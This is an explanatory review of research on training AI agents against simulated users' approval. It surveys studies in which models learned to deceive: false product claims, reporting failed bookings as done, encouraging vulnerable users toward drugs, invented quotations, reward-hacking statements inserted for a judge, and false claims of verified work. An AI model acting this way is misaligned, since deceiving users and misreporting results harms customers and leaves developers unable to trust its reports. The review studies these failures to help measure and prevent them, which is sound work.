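Replacing an agent with a better one may happen to change the mix of failures. Training an agent on a simulated user's verdicts tends to change the mix systematically, because it rewards any conversation that ends in approval, whether or not the agent did the task. If the simulated user mistakes some failures for successes, training can make those failures more common.

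### How errors move when the simulator stays the same

Suppose an agent holds 1,000 conversations before training and 1,000 after it. Some of its failures are obvious, as when it tells a customer that a return did not go through. Others are hidden, as when it reports a completed return but the order has not changed. Both before and after training, the simulator approves 90% of real successes, 90% of hidden failures and 10% of obvious failures.

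| Kind of conversation | Before training | Of these, approved | After training | Of these, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 500 | 450 | 600 | 540 |
| Failures that look like failures | 450 | 45 | 100 | 10 |
| Failures that look like successes | 50 | 45 | 300 | 270 |
| Total | 1,000 | 540 | 1,000 | 820 |

Approval rises from 54% to 82%, while success rises only from 50% to 60%. The false-approval rate rises from 18% (90 of 500 failures) to 70% (280 of 400). The wrong-approval share doubles from 17% to 34%, and Cohen's kappa falls from 0.72 to 0.22. A developer who retested the simulator on the conversations from before training would get a kappa of 0.72 again and miss the drop in agreement.

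The rewards explain why this can happen. The agent's chance of approval rises from 10% to 90% whether it turns an obvious failure into a success or into a hidden failure. Turning a hidden failure into a success doesn't raise the chance of approval, because the simulator already approves 90% of both. So the reward favours getting rid of obvious failures, and whether successes or hidden failures replace them depends on which are easier to learn. Hidden failures can be easier, because the agent needs only one sentence to claim that it returned the right item, but several correct tool calls to return it.

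In three experiments from 2024 and 2025, approval rose during training but outcomes did not improve. This does not always happen, and people have confirmed the gains from some training runs.

### Shoppers who give feedback before they know what they bought

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a chatbot to advise customers of an online shop. Each customer chooses among three products and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and may also want the lowest price. The chatbot has a table of each product's features, which the customer can learn only by asking. Two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, were trained as the chatbot. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer.

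To determine the reward, the simulated customer read conversations with two shops' chatbots and chose the more satisfactory service. In one version, it chose right after reading the conversations. In the other, called hindsight, it first decided what to buy and learned whether the product met its requirement.

The reference standard is a score for the purchase, which Liang and colleagues call true utility:

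- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product does not meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any product that meets the requirement, divided by the price the customer paid

In one conversation, televisions A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) had 8K resolution, while the record for B ($1,010) listed no resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B also had 8K and was the cheapest, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C, which scores 1.

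These are the results for Llama-2-7B with simulated customers. Ratings run from −1 to 1. DPO trains on a fixed set of compared conversations, while in PPO the policy produces new responses during training and a separate reward model scores them.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
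| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

On the original five-point scale, 0.97 is about 4.9. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of these very satisfied customers bought a product that did not meet their requirement, because only that outcome scores below zero. True utility fell steadily during training on immediate feedback and ended lower with PPO than with DPO. One would expect this difference if a policy that can try out new responses finds more ways to please customers without helping them.

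The rating instructions reserved a 5 for a chatbot that gave "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information". A customer who knows about a product's features only from the chatbot cannot tell whether the information was accurate.

### Good agreement with people did not prevent this

Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customer against people by having 30 participants deal with both shops' chatbots in each of 10 scenarios from the training set. The simulator's preferred shop matched the majority's in all 10 scenarios, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though, and matching in all of them is compatible with a true match rate of about 70%.

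Even perfect agreement would not have helped much, though, because people who have just finished two chats don't know which chatbot lied either.

The main human study had 200 participants, each of whom used one of two versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. They rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

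| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either one. Participants' first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with how well their purchase turned out.

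The study compares two trained chatbots and has no group that used the untrained one. It therefore shows that the choice of feedback matters to people, but the evidence that utility fell during training comes only from simulated customers. The shopping was also artificial, since participants chose from a few fixed questions, received prewritten replies, and finished in about five minutes without spending money. There were only 10 scenarios, so readers can infer little from the very small p-values (4 × 10⁻⁸ for true utility) about how large the difference would be for other products.

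### Why hindsight helps, and what it misses

The argument for hindsight is partly mathematical. Let *U*(*s*) be the value to the customer of the true situation *s*, such as which television has 8K. Immediate feedback reflects an average of *U* over what the customer believes after the chat, while hindsight feedback reflects an average over a separate model of the world:

immediate = E[*U*(*s*)], with *s* drawn from the customer's beliefs

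hindsight = E[*U*(*s*)], with *s* drawn from the world model

The chatbot can raise the first quantity, but not the second, just by changing what the customer believes, because the simulated outcome does not depend on the chatbot's claims. This holds even if the world model is somewhat inaccurate. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter model with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, utility after PPO was still positive, at 0.12.

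They also derive a limit on how much the consequences can matter that come after the customer gives feedback. If the customer has experienced *N* steps, each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, and the reward per step lies between *r*(min) and *r*(max), later consequences can change the comparison between two conversations by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (*r*(max) − *r*(min)) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 9 for *N* = 0, about 3.1 for *N* = 10 and about 0.05 for *N* = 50. Waiting longer therefore helps only with delayed consequences, and some consequences never become visible to the customer.

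Liang and colleagues give an example in which a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Both A ($950) and B ($770) had them, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only A. The customer bought A, would have found that the racks adjusted, and had no reason to complain. The purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81, because the customer unknowingly overpaid by $180. Hindsight could reveal that a dishwasher lacked the needed feature, but not that a cheaper one also had it. A fuller version of hindsight, which gives the simulated customer the facts about all three products, would penalise this, but real customers rarely learn that much.

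### An assistant that could not make the booking

A few months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had trained a model on user approval in situations where honesty was sure to disappoint the user (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which also simulated the user in most of the experiments. The reward was the simulated user's thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the approved and disapproved conversations, then used the updated model to collect more.

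In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the tool calls, just like τ-bench's simulated customer. Users tended to disapprove when the assistant mentioned the error. Over training, the assistant mentioned it less and instead

- claimed that the booking had gone through,
- discouraged the user from travelling, for example by bringing up the weather, or
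- carried on as if it had never tried to book, asking for more details.

The reference standard here is unusually clear, because the tool had failed and any claim of a successful booking was false. Training could not raise the number of successful bookings, so any gain in approval had to come from hiding or avoiding the failure. GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages to measure how often each tactic occurred. The experiment shows that a policy will learn such tactics when it has no honest way to win approval, but not how often it would use them if it could also make the booking.

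The researchers then tried to remove the lies by having GPT-4o-mini reject harmful conversations before training. The assistant no longer learned to claim false bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. Among the 1,000 conversations, a second judge would leave fewer failures that can earn a reward, but some would still get past both judges.

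### When only a few users are easily influenced

For anyone who measures average agreement, the most worrying result from Williams and colleagues comes from a therapy-like setting. Users describe a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most reward the assistant for sound advice, but a minority reward it for encouraging them to give in. The background descriptions of this minority suggest that they are gullible or depend heavily on the assistant.

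Even when gullible users made up only 2% of all users, the policy learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else. The result also held when cues other than an explicit statement indicated that a user was gullible.

A random sample of 150 conversations would include about three such users. Suppose the simulator's verdicts match independent annotators' on none of those three conversations and on 90% of the rest. Overall agreement would then be 88.2%, too close to 90% to alert a developer. To find the problem, the developer has to compare agreement rates across groups of users and know which groups to compare.

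Standard safety tests did not reveal the harmful advice either. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model on tests of flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, improved scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice.

An obvious objection is that the researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no real users and that some settings are unrealistic. In one, users who follow harmful advice have a good experience and reward the assistant. They argue that collecting feedback from real people on such conversations would be expensive and ethically difficult, and that the results matter as long as a small share of real users behave this way. The actual share is unknown. The objection is weaker for the booking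 setting, where the users' only weakness was that they could not see the tool calls.

The models are old and were small even at the time. The harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but those are still much smaller than current leading models.

### People's false approvals before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged the same kind of output before and after training, unlike in the two experiments above. The study involves no simulated user, but it provides the most direct measurement of how training changes people's false-approval rate.

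In the first task, Llama-2-7B answered questions about a long passage by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The researchers trained it with two different rewards, one from a model trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other from a model trained on votes in Chatbot Arena. The reference answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

In the second task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote short programs. A pilot study had found that people check a program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests. The reference standard was the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem.

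The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges worked on 250 questions for each task without knowing whether an output came from the trained or the untrained policy.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
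| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-approval rates only on questions that both policies got wrong, so the increase cannot come from the trained policy failing on different questions. In the first row, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

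Training changed the kinds of errors the policy made. Before training, its arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which raters noticed. After training, its arguments were consistent and contained invented quotations and statistics that sounded relevant. Its programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters stopped trying to follow the code and relied on their own tests. On one problem, the trained policy's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained policy's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer structure made the bug easy to find.

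The programming reward had also agreed with the raters almost as well as they agreed with each other. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between raters. The full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49 with the raters' verdicts. As with the simulated shopper, the reward missed the same problems as the people it imitated.

### Were the raters simply rushed?

Raters had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people need about 15 minutes to read. Few raters can have done more than search for the relevant part, so they had to rely on the argument they were given. With more time, they would probably have approved fewer wrong answers from both policies. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so nobody knows how much of the increase would remain if raters had longer.

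However, the time limit alone can't explain the increase in raters' errors, because it was the same before and after training. Raters used the full three minutes on answers in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training). The error rate rose for most raters (71% to 90%, depending on the task and reward).

In a control experiment, the researchers rewarded the policy for correct outputs instead. Correctness improved and false approvals rose much less, so how convincing the errors become depends on the reward, not just on training itself.

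### A reward model that never saw the story

A more serious objection is that the training in this experiment made honest improvement almost impossible. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, for which they examined the code and reran part of the experiment. They do not doubt that training on feedback can reward deception, and Carroll had led the work on simulated bookings with Williams.

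On the question task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it could reward only how convincing the argument sounded. The policy received a shortened version of each story. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of these versions ended before the information needed to answer. In the rerun, the trained policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time and argued for it.

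Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. A rising reward with flat accuracy would still mislead a developer who relied on the reward, although it would not count as reward hacking by their definition.

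The rerun covered only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward and did not repeat the human study. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut off, and a 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense code, but the rerun did not test how much either mattered. The original ratings are therefore still evidence that people approved more wrong outputs after training, but the rerun undermines the claim that this results from ordinary training practice. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, since real raters can't check everything, although their paper does not mention this.

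The supposed bug, in which a reward model reads an argument about a story without the story itself, is closer to normal practice for simulated users than for reward models in general. A simulated customer that reads the agent's messages but not its tool calls similarly has to judge a claim without the record that would confirm it.

In τ-bench's impossible customer service tasks, a correct refusal may please the customer less than a false promise, so agents trained on customers' approval would often face the same choice as the booking assistant. Agents may also make false claims when they could succeed honestly. The chatbot in Liang and colleagues' shop could have recommended television C, but it recommended B because a false claim about a cheaper product was more attractive than the truth.

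It is unclear whether larger policies would do better. A more capable agent can complete more tasks honestly, as the rerun suggests, so it has fewer failures to hide. But Li's coding judges approved failed fixes more often when they came from stronger agents, even though nobody had trained those agents on the judges' approval.

### Errors that fool the simulator but not people

Training does not always make errors subtler. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies a model as it learns, through reinforcement learning, to persuade a simulated judge in a court case. The researchers collected claims the model had fabricated at different stages of training, then asked versions from different stages whether each claim was true evidence.

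Any given version of the model recognised fabrications from later in training more easily, but later versions recognised fewer of the fabrications in any given set. No people checked the claims. If people also found the later fabrications easier to recognise, their false-approval rate would fall over training, whereas Wen and colleagues found that it rose.

The two results are compatible, because if a crude fabrication already earns the reward, training doesn't push the agent to refine it. The second trend is also a reason not to use the latest version of an agent to judge its own conversations, since the judge may get worse along with the agent.

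*OdysSim* (2026), which trains models to imitate human behaviour, used a language model to score role-played conversations on several qualities, including the relationship between the characters. The model in training began to insert statements into the dialogue that its relationship score should be perfect. The scoring model rewarded these statements, though a human reader would presumably find them absurd. The researchers added another model to detect and penalise them, and the detected rate fell from 20–25% to nearly zero. The true rate may have fallen less, because the model in training was by then being trained against the detector.

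In other tasks, the judge subtracted points for mistakes, and the model learned to give short, generic replies with little to check. An agent trained with a strict simulated user could similarly get fewer complaints by committing to less.

Crude errors make the simulator's verdicts disagree with people's, so a developer can catch them by comparing the two at the end of training. That comparison would miss the false claims about televisions, which satisfied the simulated customers and, at first, the participants. A developer can catch those errors only by checking the claims against a record of what the products could do.

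Replacing the verdict with a state check removes the reward for false claims. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a method for generating training tasks, rewards the agent only for bringing a database into the correct final state. Its stated reason is that an agent rewarded by a judge may learn to hold convincing conversations without reliably making the right changes. With a state check, the agent could still adapt to one simulated customer's habits, and its success rate in training could then overstate how well it would do with other customers.

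### What nobody seems to have measured

No paper published in 2025 or 2026 appears to report people's false-approval rate at several points during a training run. Wen and colleagues measured it only before and after training. The persuasion study covers many stages of training but relies on the model's own judgments, and participants in the study by Liang and colleagues used only finished chatbots. It is therefore unclear whether false approvals rise gradually or suddenly, and whether a developer could stop training before most of the damage occurs.

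Such a study can be small if a state check can identify the failures. A developer could save five checkpoints during training and collect 50 failed conversations from each. Annotators would need to see a similar number of successes mixed in, or they would soon learn to reject everything, so the study would need about 500 transcripts. With 50 failures per checkpoint, each false-approval rate would have a margin of error of about 11 to 14 percentage points. That is easily precise enough to detect a rise from 18% to 70%, as in the invented example, but only just precise enough to detect a rise of 24 points, the largest Wen and colleagues found.

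## Training runs whose simulated gains were checked with real people

Training with simulated users can also produce an agent that people like better. In three studies from 2025 and 2026, people used both an original agent and a trained version, and in each study they preferred at least one trained version. In two of the studies, though, the simulated user only supplied its side of the conversation, and its judgment of the result did not set the reward. Those two studies are therefore better evidence about simulators as conversation partners than as judges of an agent's success.

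### Rewarding a reply for what happens next

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to help with documents, code and maths. Training usually scores each reply on its own, which favours a complete-looking answer over a useful question. Wu's team instead had a simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, continue the conversation for up to two turns after each candidate reply. They did this three times per reply and averaged the scores of the resulting conversations:

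reward = average of [*S* − min(λ*T*, 1) + *J*]

Here *S* is how well the result matches a reference solution, *T* is the number of tokens the user reads and writes, and *J* is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was. For documents, λ was 0.0001, so a 2,000-token conversation lost 0.2.

In one coding task, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One candidate reply contains a function that also removes common words, which the user didn't request. The other is a question about how the user wants the text split. A judge that sees only these two replies rates the first higher. Both score zero when the code is tested, because the first function is wrong and the second reply contains no function. After two simulated turns, the second reply has led to code that passes every test, so it gets the higher reward.

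The simulated user gives a kind of verdict when it ends the chat, because it is instructed to do so once it judges that the assistant has met its goal. But the reward doesn't use this verdict. If the simulator missed a mistake and ended the chat, the comparison with the reference solution would still lower *S*.

### Simulated and human gains side by side

For the human test, 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three unnamed assistants: the original model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model. The conversations lasted at least eight turns and averaged about 28 minutes, including breaks.

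| | Simulated users, original → trained | People, original → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Similarity to a reference article: 32.2 → 36.8 | Rated very good (9–10): 39.3% → 56.9% |
| Conversation | Judge's interactivity score: 46 → 92 | Found it highly engaging: 42.6% → 63.8% |
| Effort | Tokens from the assistant: 2,490 → 2,000 | Time spent: down 10.4% |

The simulated figures are for the variant with the highest interactivity score. All three rows improve with both simulated users and people, but each row uses a different measure for the two groups. The simulated user had a finished article as its target, while the human writers had only a rough idea, so their writing could not be scored for similarity to a target. The interactivity score largely reflects whether the assistant asks relevant questions, and the training reward included a similar rating. The score doubled, which shows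 that training worked as intended. The participants' answers show that people also liked the result, though the gain was smaller.

The effort row doesn't show that the simulation and the people disagreed about the instructed model. Instructing the original model to ask questions cut its tokens by 12% in simulation. But people spent 10.4% less time with the trained model than with the original and 15.6% less than with the instructed one, so they must have spent about 6% longer with the instructed model than with the original. Choosing between those two by simulated token count would therefore have favored the slower one. Wu and colleagues attribute the extra time to the instructed model's unnecessary questions.

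The paper's abstract reports that user satisfaction rose by 17.6%. That equals the difference between 56.9% and 39.3%, so it is probably a 17.6-percentage-point rise in the share of people who rated their document very good, not a 17.6% rise in average satisfaction. The percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people, which are small enough that the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 35 points. The result for engagement is more certain, at 21 points with an interval from about 4 to 39.

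On a separate set of questions, training raised the share of ambiguous ones on which the model asked for clarification from 16% to 53%, but it lowered the share of clear ones the model answered directly from 90% to 72%. One participant also complained of having to repeat information.

### A simulated programmer who rates the questions

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, came closer to training on a simulated user's verdicts. Their agent, built on the 36-billion-parameter model Seed-OSS, received a vague bug report and had to find the functions that needed changing. GPT-5-Nano played the user, who had the full report, and rated the effort of answering each of the agent's questions:

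- low, if the answer was in the full report
- medium, if it was not and the user could only decline to answer
- high, if the user would have to inspect the code or do other work

The reward rose by 0.05 if a conversation had only low-effort questions, and fell by 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. It also depended on task success and on whether the agent followed the user's preferences, such as wanting one question at a time. The simulator also judged compliance with most of these preferences.

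Training raised the share of sessions the simulator rated as low-effort from 44% to 76%. When four other models served as both user and rater, the trained agent scored between 75% and 89%. This is a useful check, but the researchers report it only for the trained agent, so it doesn't show how large the improvement would be with each model.

They then recruited 33 people with programming experience, who worked through 100 real bugs with each of three agents.

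| Agent | Overall rating | Bugs resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS before training | 3.45 | 70% |
| Seed-OSS after training | 3.75 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 3.79 | 85% |

People were more satisfied with the trained agent even though it resolved almost the same share of bugs. Sun and colleagues attribute this to its better questions, which is plausible because participants said it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of its sessions. If ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, the gain of 0.30 would have a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.58. Each person contributed about nine sessions on average, so the uncertainty may be larger.

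The effort ratings held up less well. During simulated training, high-effort questions stayed rare. With people, the trained agent asked more high-effort questions than either of the others, as well as more low-effort ones. This is partly because it asked something in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the original model, but Sun's team also attribute it to a gap between simulated and real effort. People rated the agent higher overall, but its questions took effort that the simulator's ratings mostly didn't reflect.

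Participants could see the full bug report and the correct fix, which ordinary users don't have. Some still noted that the trained agent claimed to have verified its work when the tests could not run.

### Two guessing games with people

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, trained small Qwen3 models in five kinds of interaction, with Qwen3-32B as the user, and tested them in eight with GPT-4o as the user. They also replaced GPT-4o with people, but only in two guessing games. In one, the agent has to work out what the user is thinking of. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, converted from the published scores:

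| Model and user | Correct guesses out of 41 |
|---|---|
| Untrained, GPT-4o | 20 |
| Trained, GPT-4o | 25 |
| Trained, people | 32 |

Switching from GPT-4o to people added seven correct guesses, more than the five that training added. Qian and colleagues attribute the difference to people treating the game as cooperative and volunteering hints, while GPT-4o typically answered only yes, no or maybe. The untrained model might have benefited from those hints just as much. No one tested the untrained model with people, so the results show that the trained model can work with people, but not that training improved its performance with them.

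Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers had fine-tuned the models on conversations in which GPT-4o played both the agent and the user, so GPT-4o was also not an entirely new partner.

Most of the rewards in *UserRL* depend on the agent getting something right, but the reward in its persuasion task depends on the simulated user's opinion. The user starts out strongly agreeing with a claim, and the agent earns a sixth of a point for each step the user moves towards strong disagreement. An agent could score well by learning which arguments sway Qwen3-32B in particular. The researchers did not test this task with people, although it is the closest of the eight tasks to training on a simulated user's verdict.

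### Why a second simulator proves less

If an agent has merely learned one simulator's quirks, its advantage should shrink when it meets a different one. This makes a second simulator a worthwhile test. But the second simulator may share the first one's errors, and then the advantage survives for the wrong reason. Split the measured gain into three parts:

measured gain = true gain + change in shared error + change in this simulator's own error

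Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that the choice of simulated user matters, in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a model instructed to role-play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages to ChatGPT. Two language models judged the conversations and set the reward.

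| Tested with | Original assistant | Trained with role-player | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player (score, 0–100) | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Another fine-tuned simulator, different data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People (share preferring it to the original) | | 50.6% | 58.1% |

In the study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the original only 50.6% of the time (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The simulated results had suggested a real improvement. The assistant gained 20 points with the role-player and 12 with each of the two fine-tuned simulators, which had not been used in its training.

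Errors shared by the simulators are one possible reason, and bias in the judges is another. The same two models scored every simulated conversation in the table, so changing the simulator did not remove any bias in their scoring. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because participants did only writing tasks, while the simulated conversations covered many subjects. Participants also saw two replies side by side at each turn and continued from the one they preferred, so each assistant was partly building on the other's work. That could make a difference that develops over a whole conversation harder to detect.

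A second simulator was still informative because it ranked the two trained assistants in the same order as people did. The assistants were almost tied when tested with the role-player, at 88.5 and 88.7, but about 10 points apart when tested with the fine-tuned simulators. People also preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, choosing it in 57.3% of direct comparisons. However, the second simulator greatly overstated how much the weaker assistant had improved, if it had improved at all.

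Zerhoudi's study of survey answers shows why agreement among simulators can't establish that they match people. Zerhoudi estimated the error that six models shared in some countries and subtracted it from their estimates for other countries, which reduced the average error from 0.194 to 0.129. The correction was the same for all six models, so it didn't change how much they disagreed, and their disagreement could not have revealed the error. About 65% of the shared error was also constant across countries, so that part cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared two countries.

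When an agent is compared before and after training, the error that simulators share cancels out only if it is the same for both versions, which is unlikely when training favours whatever the simulator overrates. Survey answers are a different kind of output from task judgements, so how much error simulators share when they judge tasks is unknown.

*MIMESIS*, from October 2026, gives an example closer to customer service. A fixed GPT-5.5 agent succeeded on 82.4% to 84.4% of τ-bench tasks when three leading models played the customer, and on 63.6% when people did. The simulated rates are within two points of each other, but all are about 20 points too high. The size of the gap is uncertain because Zhou and colleagues had already reported exactly 63.6% for people using an older agent, GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* reuses that figure, part of the gap is due to the newer agent.

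The *MIMESIS* researchers also trained an agent with their own simulator. It outperformed an agent trained with GPT-5.5 simulating the user under all nine simulators that neither agent had trained with. This is stronger evidence than a win under one simulator, but the nine results are not independent because all the simulators are language models. The researchers tested the trained agent only with simulated users, so it remains unknown whether people would notice the improvement.

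### What a better average leaves open

When people prefer a trained agent, that shows it serves them better on average in the tasks they tried, but not that the simulator's individual verdicts are still right. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, the agent's success rate and the simulator's false-approval rate both rose. A user study could correctly find that this agent had improved, and the developer would still be wrong to trust the simulator's next approval.

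People can also miss a failure when rating an agent, as they did at first with the shopping chatbots trained by Liang and colleagues. This is less likely in writing tasks, where the user can read the whole document, than in tasks where the result is in a database or a code project. None of the four human tests took place in a live product, where a customer would eventually discover that a refund had not arrived.

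### The study that would answer the question

To find out whether verdicts on an agent's success stay reliable during training, a developer would have to save versions of the agent before, during and after training, give each version the same tasks, and record the verdict on every conversation. The verdicts should come from the simulator or judge that supplies the reward, with its model and prompt unchanged throughout.

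Annotators would then judge a shuffled sample of conversations without knowing which version produced each one. They should see the tool calls and final state as well as the messages, or they could believe the same false claims as the simulator. At least two should judge each conversation, because people may also disagree more about those from later versions.

For each version, the developer would report both the false-approval rate and the false-rejection rate, because a single agreement figure could stay the same while one rate rose and the other fell. Later versions need larger samples because a better agent produces fewer failures to examine.

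A second training run, rewarded by a state check instead of the verdict, would help explain the result. If false approvals rose only in the run rewarded by verdicts, the agent would probably have learned to exploit the verdicts. If false approvals rose equally in both runs, a likelier explanation is that stronger agents make subtler mistakes, as Li's results suggest.

No published training run appears to have followed this design.

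| Study | Did the simulated user's own ratings affect the reward? | Which versions did people use? | Error rates of verdicts at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | No | Original and trained | Not reported |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes, for effort and preferences | Original and trained | Not reported |
| Qian and colleagues | Yes, in the persuasion task | Trained only | Not reported |
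| Suh and colleagues | No | Original and trained | Not reported |

Wen and colleagues came closest, but they compared the false-approval rates of human raters, not of a simulator or judge that supplied the reward.

Suh and colleagues could partly determine, without recruiting anyone else, whether the judging or the simulated conversations caused the mismatch. Their participants made at least 450 choices for each pair of assistants. The two judges that had set the training reward could score the same pairs of replies, and the researchers could compare those scores with each choice people made. If the judges consistently favoured the assistant trained with the role-player where people were evenly split, the judging would be at least partly at fault. If the judges were evenly split too, the simulated conversations would be the more likely cause.
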